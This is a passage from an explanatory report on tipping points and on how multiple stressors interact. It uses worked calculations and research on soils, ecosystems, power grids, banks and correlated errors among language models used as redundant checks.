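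Ashwin and colleagues produced each kind of tipping separately in one simple climate model, which calculates the Earth's average temperature from incoming and outgoing heat. The model has a reinforcing feedback because cooling spreads ice, which reflects sunlight and causes more cooling. Slowly reducing the sunlight removed the warm state. With constant sunlight, random fluctuations tipped the system. In the third experiment, they shifted the settings for the planet's reflectivity from one fixed pair of values to another. The temperature recovered when the shift's rate was 0.18 per year, but underwent runaway change at 0.19.

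The third route matters for AI because the stressors can grow quickly. Abrams and colleagues include rapid technological disruption among the fast-changing pressures that make this kind of tipping increasingly relevant. Slowing a stressor could protect an institution at risk of such tipping, even if the stressor eventually reaches the same level. But faster change isn't always worse, since Ashwin and colleagues note that a system may pass through a dangerous range of conditions too quickly to tip.

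A system can also cross a tipping point and still recover if the stress eases soon enough. In the equation, suppose that c jumps from 0.3 to 0.4, where the good state no longer exists. The state moves so slowly at first that it takes almost 15 units of time to pass −0.34, whereas at c = 0 the system halves a small disturbance in about a third of a unit. If c returns to 0.3 before the state passes −0.34, the system recovers. Hastings and colleagues make the same point about coral reefs, where fairly quick action could rescue a reef already moving toward another state.

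### What counts as a qualitatively different outcome?

In the squared-load example, the harm is 49 instead of the expected 25, but it is the same kind of harm. Even extreme size doesn't by itself make an outcome qualitatively different. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, suggest the death of at least 10% of humanity as a rough mark for a global catastrophe, and a harm that grew linearly could reach that mark.

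Their account of resilience is a better guide to differences in kind. A resilient system can absorb a disturbance and reorganise while keeping essentially the same function, structure, identity and feedbacks. On that basis, an outcome could count as qualitatively different for three reasons, illustrated here by a hospital group under cyberattack.

The group might settle into another stable state. After the attacks stop, it could remain short of patients because it has too few staff, and be unable to hire more staff because it has too few patients to pay for them. It might instead lose a function, such as emergency treatment, even if only for a week. Or it might lose the ability to recover. All its departments may be working, but if the people who knew how to rebuild its systems have left, the next ordinary failure could last for months.

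Losing a function and moving to a new stable state can occur separately. A power cut takes away a function, but if engineers restart the grid the next day, its customers have not moved to a new stable state. Abrams and colleagues nevertheless classify the collapse of a power grid as a tipping point, because the grid doesn't restart by itself. The classification depends on whether the engineers are part of the system. They are outside the grid but inside the society that runs it, so the same blackout can be a tipping point for the grid and a brief disturbance for the society. Anyone who claims that AI harms would produce a different kind of outcome should therefore specify which system they mean and what it would lose.

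### The dispute over the term

Researchers disagree about whether "tipping point" is a useful term. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, object that it now covers things with too little in common, from the collapse of an Atlantic ocean current to food waste and the price of clean energy. Even the standard climate examples lack some of the features people associate with the term. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and self-reinforcing, but it isn't abrupt on a human timescale. Arctic summer sea ice seems to shrink in proportion to warming.

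The level of a tipping point can also be less definite than the word "point" suggests. One review estimated, with low confidence, that the threshold for the Atlantic current lies between 1.4 and 8.0°C of warming. In at least some climate models, there may be no single threshold, because the current collapses in some runs and survives in others with identical emissions.

Kopp and colleagues are even more sceptical about tipping points in societies. The early research on tipping points concerned American neighbourhoods that were said to change from mostly white to mostly Black once the non-white population passed a certain share, but later evidence has cast doubt on even that example. Social changes that look abrupt often have causes going back decades, and calling them tipping points can make them seem inevitable.

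They also suspect that the term promotes fear and fatalism. There is little evidence for this. In one survey experiment, people who read about tipping points did not differ significantly from people who read about gradual climate change in how controllable they thought climate change was. This counts equally against the worry that talk of tipping points paralyses people and the hope that it spurs them to act.

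According to Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as "Tipping Points" May Backfire*, Lenton, who did much to establish the term in climate science, said the critics had misrepresented efforts to clarify it. He also worked on the 2026 synthesis by Abrams and colleagues, which answers the charge of vagueness with three defining properties: self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour, and persistence. Gradual global warming doesn't qualify because it lacks self-reinforcing feedback, and Arctic sea ice may lack both threshold behaviour and persistence.

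The synthesis concedes that a threshold is rarely one fixed number. The Amazon rainforest might survive 50% deforestation under some conditions and collapse at 20% under others. Allowing for this variation is more realistic, but it makes a claimed threshold harder to refute, because someone can always say that other conditions were favourable. Applying the three properties also takes judgement. Abrams and colleagues don't count the spread of smartphones as a tipping point because it had no sharp threshold, yet they count the spread of electric cars because of its S-shaped curve, which could equally describe a smooth response.

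Börner and Dijkstra accept much of the criticism but propose a different solution. They would define a tipping event, rather than a tipping point, as a persistent nonlinear transition driven by a self-amplifying feedback. The transition need not be abrupt or irreversible, so their definition would include some reversible changes that the synthesis excludes. Their approach also helps with the climate models that give different results for identical emissions. The threshold in those models may lie in the state of the system, like the ridge in the landscape, and random fluctuations carry some runs over it but not others.

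Börner and Dijkstra also offer a test. A researcher fits a linear model to the record of a stress and its effects, then looks for a lasting departure from that model that a known feedback can explain. In a detailed climate simulation, a linear model roughly matched the strength of the Atlantic current under medium emissions, and the current recovered. Under high emissions, the same model persistently underestimated how much the current would weaken, by more than 5 million cubic metres of water per second. The test works only after the event and needs long records from before and after it. Börner and Dijkstra leave open how their definition applies to systems that adapt, such as societies and the technology they use.

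## How can two stressors that are harmless alone be disastrous together?

Two stressors can push a system toward the same tipping point, overload the same people, make failures spread faster, or make a safeguard and its backup fail together. For each case, a short calculation shows how the two together can do great damage even though either alone does little or none. The calculations also show what happens if a government then removes only one stressor, which may be all it can do quickly.

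### Two pushes toward one tipping point

In the equation dx/dt = c + x − x³, the good state disappears when the stress c rises above 0.385, and the bad state disappears when c falls below −0.385. Suppose c starts at −0.5 and two stressors each add 0.5.

| Stressors present | Stress c | State x |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.5 | −1.19 |
| Either one | 0 | −1.00 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1.19 |
| One, after both | 0 | 1.00 |
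| Neither, after both | −0.5 | −1.19 |

Either stressor alone worsens x by 0.19. If their effects simply added, the two together would worsen it by 0.38, but x changes by 2.38 because the good state no longer exists. Removing one stressor then lowers x only to 1.00, even though the system coped well with that much stress before. Officials have to remove both stressors to restore the starting state.

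The stressors' contributions add, since each raises c by 0.5 whether or not the other is present. Their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects because of the shape of the response curve, as with the mixture of eight half-doses. To foresee the disaster, an official would need to know how close the threshold is, and studying each stressor separately would not reveal that.

Many pairs of stressors would not reach the threshold. If each added 0.44 instead of 0.5, c would reach 0.38 and x would settle at −0.63, which is worse than before but still in the good state. The system also recovers from a short overlap, with x falling back to −1.00 if the second stressor ends within about 5 units of time.

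Removing both stressors ends the bad state here only because c started below −0.385. If c had started at −0.3, the bad state would have continued after they were removed.

### One team with two workloads

Suppose a security team can clear 10 incidents a day. Attacks on hospitals cause 6 incidents a day, and attacks on banks cause 5. In the simplest model of a queue, incidents arrive at random and the team handles them one at a time. The average time from an incident's arrival to its repair is then 1/(capacity − arrivals) days. That is a quarter of a day if only hospitals are attacked and a fifth of a day if only banks are. If both are attacked, 11 incidents arrive each day and the backlog grows by one a day without limit.

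The delay grows well before that point. It is half a day at 8 incidents a day, one day at 9, and ten days at 9.9, so the last few incidents below the team's limit add far more delay than the first few.

The team recovers gradually if one stressor goes away. If the bank attacks stop after 30 days, the team has a backlog of about 30 incidents and can clear 4 more a day than arrive, so it catches up in about a week. But an overload can also reduce capacity. If exhausted staff resign and the team can then clear only 5.5 incidents a day, the hospital attacks alone will keep the backlog growing. The team has then passed a tipping point, and it will not recover until it hires people or the attacks become rarer.

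When two workloads share a team, the danger comes from planning for each as if the other did not exist, not from the sharing itself. If two teams that can each clear 10 incidents a day merged into one that could clear 20, the merged team would resolve incidents from both streams in a ninth of a day on average, faster than either team had managed with its own stream.

Hospitals offer some evidence of how shared capacity runs out. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013) studied 82,280 high-risk patients in 83 German hospitals. It estimated that the risk of death stayed level until 92.5% of a department's beds were full, then rose. The researchers argue that managers first ask staff to work overtime, bring in temporary nurses and cancel planned operations, and that when these options run out, doctors and nurses cut corners and make more mistakes. High occupancy accounted for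 one in seven deaths among the 17% of patients who experienced it, but only 78 of the 4,247 deaths in the whole sample.

Kuntz and colleagues also estimated that nearby hospitals could have avoided 34% of those 78 deaths by pooling their beds. If risk rose in a straight line with occupancy, pooling would have saved nobody, because moving a patient would lower the risk in one hospital and raise it equally in another. The 92.5% occupancy level that they call a tipping point is better described as a reversible threshold, because nothing in their explanation would keep mortality high once beds were free again.

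Other studies disagree about where such a threshold lies and whether one exists. *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland* reports that about 81% of patients survived for 40 days whether intensive-care units were 50% or 70% full, but only 78% did when units were 80% full. *A multivariable analysis to predict variations in hospital mortality* says earlier research found a linear link between occupancy and deaths, though the link was especially strong above 90%, and notes that nobody has run a prospective controlled study. According to *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices*, the best occupancy level may depend on a hospital's size and specialty. There is therefore better evidence that crowding does more harm when a hospital is nearly full than there is for any particular threshold.

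### Failures that spread

Suppose each failure causes 0.8 further failures on average. Those cause 0.64 more, then 0.512, and so on, so the whole cascade averages 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 failures including the first. Now suppose two stressors each increase the average number of further failures per failure by 20%. One might add connections between computer systems, while the other delays repairs.

| Stressors present | Further failures per failure | Average size of a cascade |
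|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 | 5 |
| Either one | 0.96 | 25 |
| Both | 1.15 | no limit |

The stressors don't interact on the multiplicative scale, because each multiplies the spread by 1.2 with or without the other. But small changes in the spread can greatly change the size of a cascade. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) explains that in this kind of model, the average cascade size grows without limit as the spread approaches one further failure per failure. Calling either stressor "harmless alone" is a stretch, since either makes cascades five times as large, but a society that can repair 25 failures might hardly notice.

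Even with both stressors, most cascades die out. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for rare and independent events, about 75% of cascades stop, after about seven failures on average. The other 25% continue until there is little left to damage. A run of small cascades could therefore make the system look safer than it was with one stressor, when cascades averaged 25 failures.

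Removing one stressor brings the spread back to 0.96, so every cascade eventually dies out, though it may take a long time. If 100 parts have just failed, they will cause another 2,400 failures on average at 0.96, but only 400 if both stressors are gone and the spread is 0.8. Failed parts stay broken until someone repairs them.

The same stressors are much less dangerous to a system that starts further from the threshold. If the spread started at 0.5, one stressor would raise it to 0.6 and both would raise it to 0.72. The average cascade would grow from 2 failures to 2.5 with one stressor and 3.6 with both.

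Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, measured the spread in simulated blackouts on a standard test grid with 118 nodes. The spread was 0.45 when they counted only failed power lines and 0.48 when they counted only cuts in supply. Counting both gave 0.55, and including nodes that had lost their connection to the grid gave 0.64. An analyst who counts only one kind of failure will underestimate the spread. Even at 0.64, though, there were fewer than three failures in total for each initial one, so this grid was still far from the threshold.

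Errors can spread between AI agents in a similar way, when one agent relies on a false statement in another's message. In the model in *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an error grows at first if the chance of passing it on, multiplied by a measure of how densely the agents are connected, exceeds the rate at which agents drop or correct it. If the chance is 5% per round, the connection measure is 4 and the correction rate is 25%, the product is 20%, so the error fades. Raising either the chance or the connection measure by a fifth brings the product to 24%, which is still too low for the error to grow, but raising both by a fifth brings it to 28.8%, which is enough.

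### Backups that fail together

Suppose a bank has a human reviewer and a rule-based filter check every large payment. Each misses 1% of fraudulent payments. If their mistakes are independent, 1 in 10,000 fraudulent payments gets past both.

The bank then replaces the reviewer with a language model that also misses 1%. The rate of undetected fraud stays the same as long as the model's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's. Replacing only the filter would also have been harmless. But if the bank replaces both with the same model, the two checks may miss exactly the same payments, which would raise the rate to nearly 1 in 100. Because each replacement has no effect alone, the interaction is present on any scale used to measure the rate. The bank can easily restore the old rate for future payments by bringing back either the reviewer or the original filter.

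Engineers call this a common-cause failure. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), it requires a cause of failure and a coupling factor that exposes several components to it. At the bank, the model's blind spot is the cause, and the decision to use the model for both checks is the coupling factor. This differs from a cascade because neither check affects the other. Testing the checks separately would not reveal the problem, because each still misses 1%.

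Safety engineers often measure the risk of shared failures with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from events that disable the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as the default method in standards such as IEC 61508. If two checks each fail 1% of the time, and 10% of each check's failures come from such events, the two fail together about 11 times in 10,000.

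Researchers who study AI models more often use the correlation ρ between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if two equally accurate models fail on exactly the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often both fail:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate error rates. With both at 1%, the results are:

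| Correlation ρ | Joint failures per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 |

If two checks each fail in 1% of cases, even a correlation of 0.1 between their failures makes joint failures about eleven times as common as they would be if the checks were independent. In 10,000 cases, both checks would fail together about 11 times instead of once. The second check is still worth having, because one check alone would fail 100 times.

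### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Hacker and colleagues distinguish between harm caused by one model that everyone uses and harm caused by several similar models failing together. Buying models from different companies protects against the second kind only if those models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

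AI models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies on 568 questions. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

Such similarity makes a panel of models much less useful than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, nine models provide about 2.2 independent votes, by the standard formula 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), and adding more similar models could not raise the number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Differences in item difficulty explained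 at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often the whole group fails together. If three models are each wrong half the time, and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together in a quarter of cases or never. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, about twice what the pairwise correlations predicted. Because there were few such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, joint failure was rare with multiple-choice answers but rose to 12.7% when the models had to write their own.

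Choosing models from different families may do little to reduce joint failures. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using readings of the models' internal activity. With one method, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26 and jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 0.36 and 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer joint failures because, under the formula, these also depend on each model's error rate.

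More capable models could be safer as backups even if their errors are more correlated. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3, fail together in 3.7% of cases. If the error rate fell to 2% and the correlation rose to 0.5, they would fail together in only about 1%.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defence program independently. The programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if their errors were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

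Redundancy still helped. The programs failed an average of 387 times each, but groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%.

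All these studies measured ordinary mistakes, but an attacker looks for inputs that defeat a safeguard. Kolt and colleagues note that a weakness to one type of attack can extend to other models with a similar design. A bank that relies on two such models could therefore see both fail together more often during an attack than its tests suggested.

### Stressors that offset each other

One stressor can also weaken the other. Suppose the security team that clears 10 incidents a day faces 6 break-ins and 5 reports of false articles a day. If the break-ins knock enough websites offline to halve the reports, the team receives 8.5 incidents a day instead of 11. By the same calculations, the average incident then takes 16 hours, longer than with either stressor alone, but the backlog no longer keeps growing.

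In a cascade, the second stressor can more than cancel the first. If each failure causes an average of 0.8 further failures, a stressor that increases the spread by 20% and another that cuts a quarter of the connections through which failures spread together lower that average to 0.72. The average cascade then has 3.6 failures, compared with 5 when neither stressor was present. Losing the connections may do harm of its own, so the society isn't necessarily better off, but it is further from the threshold.

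Removing one of two offsetting stressors can therefore cause a disaster. Suppose that in dx/dt = c + x − x³, c starts at −0.5, a flood of false news adds 1.0, and an internet outage subtracts 0.6 because fewer people see the news. With both present, c is −0.1 and x is −1.05, safely in the good state. When engineers restore the internet, c rises to 0.5 and the system tips into the bad state. Another outage would bring c back to −0.1, but x would fall only to 0.95, so the system would remain in the bad state. If officials had stopped the false news before the internet came back, the system would have stayed in the good state.

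### Stronger feedback

Reinforcing feedback makes tipping possible, but it can also protect a good state. For example, people may trust a bank partly because other people keep their money there. A bad rumour then has little effect while most customers stay, but once most have left, a good rumour has little effect either.

We can vary the strength of the reinforcing feedback by writing the equation as dx/dt = c + kx − x³, where the feedback strengthens as k increases. As before, c starts at −0.5 and each of the two stressors adds 0.5.

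| Feedback k | Neither stressor | One | Both | One, after both | Neither, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.79 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | −0.79 |
| 1 | −1.19 | −1.00 | 1.19 | 1.00 | −1.19 |
| 1.5 | −1.37 | −1.22 | −1.00 | −1.22 | −1.37 |

Without reinforcing feedback, each stressor worsens x by 0.79, the effects add up, and each ends when its stressor is removed. With k at 1, the feedback holds x near −1 when only one stressor is present, so either stressor looks almost harmless alone. The same feedback makes the outcome worse when both stressors are present and keeps x high after one is removed.

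With k at 1.5, the two stressors together no longer tip the system, because c would have to exceed 0.707. A third stressor that added 0.3 to c would tip it. Removing all three would then return c to −0.5, but the system would stay in the bad state, with x settling at 1.00. Restoring the good state without lowering c further would require pushing x itself below 0.37.

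## What has happened when ecosystems, power grids and markets came under several stresses at once?

Soil is one of the few systems to which researchers have applied many stresses at once and measured the result. Matthias Rillig of Freie Universität Berlin and his colleagues tested ten stressors and reported the results in a 2019 paper, *The role of multiple global change factors in driving soil functions*. The stressors were warming, drought, nitrogen, salt, a heavy metal, microplastics, antibiotics, fungicides, herbicides and insecticides. Testing every combination would have taken 1,024 treatments, so the team applied each stressor alone and then random sets of increasing size, up to all ten, to soil samples of about 30 grams each.

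Soil functions and fungal diversity declined as the number of stressors rose, whichever stressors were drawn. The number therefore predicted the direction of change but not its size. According to *How multiple factors of climate change affect soil* (2019), exact responses became very difficult or impossible to predict as the sets grew, though knowing which stressors they contained still helped. Most surprisingly, the soil began to repel water. Rillig writes in TheScienceBreaker's *How many factors of global change affect soils* that this happened with five, eight and ten stressors, and that the results for one or two had given no sign of it.

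A decline that grows with the number of stressors doesn't by itself show that they interact, because a larger set is more likely to include any one harmful stressor. A random set of two out of ten has a 20% chance of containing salt, and a set of eight has an 80% chance. If salt did all the damage, the average damage would still be four times as large in the sets of eight. This objection doesn't apply to the result for water repellency, because single stressors barely changed the time a drop of water took to soak in.

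The type of stressor, however, clearly mattered for the soil's bacteria. Rodríguez del Río, Scheu and Rillig (2025), in *Soil microbial responses to multiple global change factors as assessed by metagenomics*, analysed the DNA in 70 samples from the experiment. The ten samples with eight stressors fell into two groups with different bacteria, seven with salt and three without. Heavy metal and salt each predicted bacterial diversity better than the number of stressors did.

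In *Number and dissimilarity of global change factors influences soil properties and functions*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) applied sets of two, five and eight stressors, drawn from a pool of 12, to soil and compared the results with predictions from three rules that assume no interaction. No single stressor significantly changed how fast the soil decomposed organic matter, and neither did sets of two or five, but sets of eight slowed it. The results for eight stressors differed significantly from the sum of the single effects, so adding up small effects does not explain them.

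For acidity and for how well clumps of soil held together in water, however, the best-fitting rule in the same soils was that the strongest stressor in a set determines the outcome and the others add nothing. Synergies in decomposition and in the activity of two enzymes were more common when the stressors in a set had dissimilar effects.

In another experiment from Rillig's laboratory, reported in *Global change factors differ in effect when acting alone*, Rongstock, Li and colleagues (2026) applied six urban stressors to soil singly, all together, and with one left out at a time. All six together did strong damage. Leaving out nitrogen, tyre particles or a detergent-like chemical made no detectable difference, so most of the damage seems to have come from salt, drought and warming. Unlike in the 2019 experiment, drought alone made the soil about as water-repellent as all six stressors did.

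Warming alone raised the activity of one soil enzyme, but removing warming from the mixture of stressors also raised that activity. A stressor that helps healthy soil can therefore harm soil that is already under stress. Because the effect reverses direction, rescaling the measurements, for example by taking logarithms, cannot remove the interaction.

A system's own defences may also weaken under combined stress. Yang, Ryo and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple anthropogenic pressures eliminate the effects of soil microbial diversity*, prepared 370 small soil systems. They diluted the microbes in half of them until 64% of the bacterial types and 53% of the fungal types were gone. With up to four stressors, the more diverse soils performed better on several measures. With more stressors, this advantage disappeared, mainly because fewer fungi were left. Tests with only one or two stressors would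 therefore have overestimated the benefit of diversity under many.

That result may not generalize. *Soil Biodiversity Supports Agroecosystem Services Under Multiple Global Change Factors* reports that the diversity of fungi, invertebrates and protists mattered more to the overall functioning of farm soils as the number of stressors increased. Outside the laboratory, Freie Universität Berlin's *New Nature publication on the human and natural stressors threatening soil ecosystems* (2023) describes two worldwide surveys in which soils with more stressors at high levels provided fewer services. These surveys can't show what caused the difference.

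### Four model ecosystems

Nobody can run such an experiment on a whole fishery or forest, so researchers use models. *Earlier collapse of Anthropocene ecosystems driven by multiple faster and noisier drivers* (Willcock, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) uses four existing computer models, each with one main stressor that rises over time. It adds one or two further stressors and random fluctuations ("noise"), then reports when the ecosystem changes abruptly. The table gives the median time of collapse when the main stressor rises fairly slowly.

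| Model | Main stressor | Main stressor only | Extra stressors and strong noise | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagoon fishery in India | More people fishing | Year 2047 | Year 2035 | 38% |
| Lake | Phosphorus inflow | Step 848 | Step 388 | 54% |
| Forest | Warming | Step 238 | Step 92 | 61% |
| Easter Island | Tree clearance | Step 1,179 | Step 225 | 81% |

The percentages describe time, not damage. The fishery's future scenarios start in 2015, so a collapse in 2035 instead of 2047 takes away 12 of the 32 years that remained. (A step is a year in the forest and Easter Island models and has no unit in the lake model.)

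Extra stressors also lowered the threshold for collapse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lake withstood a main stressor of up to 0.348 acting alone. It could collapse at 0.312 with a second stressor at 0.3, and at 0.270 with a third also at 0.3. But with all the extra stressors present, collapses below the single-stressor threshold made up only 1.2% of the total in the fishery model and 14.8% in the Easter Island model, with the other two models in between. So in most runs that collapsed, the main stressor was already high enough to cause a collapse alone, and the others made it happen sooner.

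Willcock and colleagues call the effects of extra stressors and noise synergistic because collapse came sooner with both than with either alone. But two effects that merely added up would also bring collapse sooner, so this result doesn't show that the combined effect was greater than the sum of the two.

Willcock and colleagues chose models that could produce abrupt change, so their results don't show how many real ecosystems have a threshold. They note that observational evidence of ecosystems tipping between alternative stable states is limited. Stress only rises in their simulations, so the results also don't show whether a threshold is a tipping point or reversible, and the researchers avoid the term "tipping point".

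The larger figures may be too high. The smallest shift was in the fishery model, which is the most complex of the four. It has over 100 variables and is the one researchers have checked against historical data. Willcock and colleagues suggest that complex systems may have more balancing feedback, and that their own figures could be worst cases. The Easter Island model, which had the largest shift, assumes a doubtful history in which the islanders destroyed their own society by felling its palms. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024) found no genetic trace of a population collapse in the 1600s.

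### What the broad counts show

Individual experiments may attract attention because their results are striking, so researchers have counted outcomes across many experiments to find out how often stressors reinforce each other. In *Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems*, Crain, Kroeker and Halpern (2008) classified 171 marine and coastal studies. The combined effect was additive in 26%, synergistic in 36% and antagonistic in 38%. In *Net effects of multiple stressors in freshwater ecosystems*, Jackson and colleagues (2016) classified 286 responses to pairs of stressors as 16% additive, 28% synergistic and 41% antagonistic. In the remaining 15%, the combined effect went in the opposite direction from the one expected.

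Côté, Darling and Brown (2016) reviewed four decades of such research in *Interactions among ecosystem stressors and their importance in conservation* and concluded that synergies are not the most common type of interaction. The presence of two stressors is therefore not enough reason to assume that they reinforce each other. However, this evidence is mostly about pairs. In the studies that Crain and colleagues reviewed, adding a third stressor changed the interaction in two-thirds of cases and doubled the number of synergies.

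The shares also depend on how researchers define "no interaction" and on the size of the experiments. If two stressors that act independently kill 40% and 50% of a population separately, they kill 70% together. This counts as antagonistic under the additive rule, which predicts 90%. Severe stressors will therefore tend to look antagonistic under that rule. Results from small experiments tend to look additive, because researchers usually report an interaction only if the result falls outside the margin of error, which is wider in small experiments.

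Synergy and thresholds are separate questions, and the largest search for thresholds found few. In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) combined 36 meta-analyses covering more than 4,600 measured impacts on natural communities. If thresholds were common, responses should have jumped at some level of pressure, but they rarely detected a jump. Responses mostly grew larger and more variable as pressure increased.

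The main reply is that such data could contain real thresholds that go undetected. Hillebrand and colleagues simulated data with thresholds and found that small random variation was enough to conceal them. Pooling data from different places can also conceal them. If one of 100 lakes turns cloudy at a nutrient level of 1, another at 2, and so on up to 100, a graph of the share of cloudy lakes against the nutrient level is a straight line, even though every lake has a sharp threshold.

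Hillebrand and colleagues conclude that, whether or not the thresholds exist, managers shouldn't expect to find a safe limit and stay just below it. In the example, each unit of nutrients adds a 1% chance of losing the lake for an official who doesn't know its threshold, so the official's risk is proportional to the stress even though the lake's response isn't.

### Networks that depend on each other

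Thresholds are easier to demonstrate in networks, at least in theory. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) begins with the Italian blackout of 2003. Power station shutdowns disabled parts of the communication network, which caused more power stations to fail.

In the model, each node in one network has a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the main connected part of its own network. If some nodes in the first network fail, they cut others off from the main part. The partners of all these nodes then fail, which cuts off more nodes in the second network, and failures pass back and forth until no more nodes fail.

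We can calculate where it stops. Suppose that links run at random between nodes, with four links per node on average, that a share p of the nodes survives the initial damage, and that S is the share still working at the end. For a single large network,

S = p(1 − e^(−4S))

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the working part. In two interdependent networks, a node needs such a link in both, so the term is squared:

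S = p(1 − e^(−4S))²

| Nodes removed at first | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and disappears when 75% of its nodes are gone. The pair does almost as well under light damage, but when about 38.6% of nodes are gone, it collapses from 31% of its original size to nothing. The pair's response to light damage is therefore a poor guide to its response to heavy damage.

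This collapse depends on every node needing its partner. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) showed in a follow-up, *Interdependent Networks: Reducing the Coupling Strength Leads to a Change from a First to Second Order Percolation Transition*, that the decline becomes gradual again if enough nodes can work without a partner, as a telephone exchange with its own generator can.

Links between real networks are also useful. In *Reducing cascading failure risk by increasing infrastructure network interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) modelled how electricity actually flows and let the communication network help control the grid during a cascade. Closer links between the two made the grid safer in all but the most extreme case they examined. Abrupt collapse is therefore a real property of one kind of dependence, but the model that produces it leaves out the benefits for which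 engineers connect the networks.

### Banks that owe each other money

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) found that dense links between banks make a financial system more stable if losses are small, but spread the damage if losses are large.

A simplified example shows why. Ten banks each have capital of 10, the loss a bank can bear before it fails. If one bank loses more than 10, the excess falls on the banks that lent to it. Those banks may fail too and pass on the losses they can't cover.

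| Who lends to whom | Failures after a loss of 55 | Failures after a loss of 145 |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank borrows from one other, in a ring | 5 | 10 |
| Each bank borrows from all nine others | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, all linked within each group | 5 | 5 |

After the loss of 55, the first bank covers 10 and leaves 45 unpaid. In the ring, a single lender bears all 45, fails, and passes on 35, and the chain continues until five banks have failed. If all nine other banks share the 45, each loses 5 and survives. But this fully linked system has a sharp threshold at 100, the total capital of the ten banks. A loss of 99 brings down one bank, and a loss of 101 brings down all ten. In the ring, failures increase step by step as the loss grows.

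Splitting the banks into two groups protects half of them from the large loss, but depositors lose 95 instead of 45. The five banks in the affected group can absorb only 50 of the 145.

It is less clear how often this happens to real banks. In *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, Upper (2011) reviewed simulations based on banks' actual lending and judged that this kind of contagion is unlikely but could bring down a substantial part of a banking system.

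Financial firms can also harm one another without lending to one another. In August 2007, several American hedge funds that traded shares by computer suffered unusually large losses within a few days. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to meet a demand for cash. This pushed prices against other funds with similar portfolios, which then sold too, following their own rules for limiting losses. If Khandani and Lo are right, reinforcing feedback turned a single sale into losses across the industry, but it stopped when the selling did. The strategies recovered much of their value on August 10, so the episode looks more like a reversible threshold than a tipping point.

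### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. A 49-member expert panel for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributed the blackout to "a combination of many interacting factors" (ENTSO-E, 2026).

The problem was excessive voltage. Operators control voltage with reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lines that carry little current tend to raise it.

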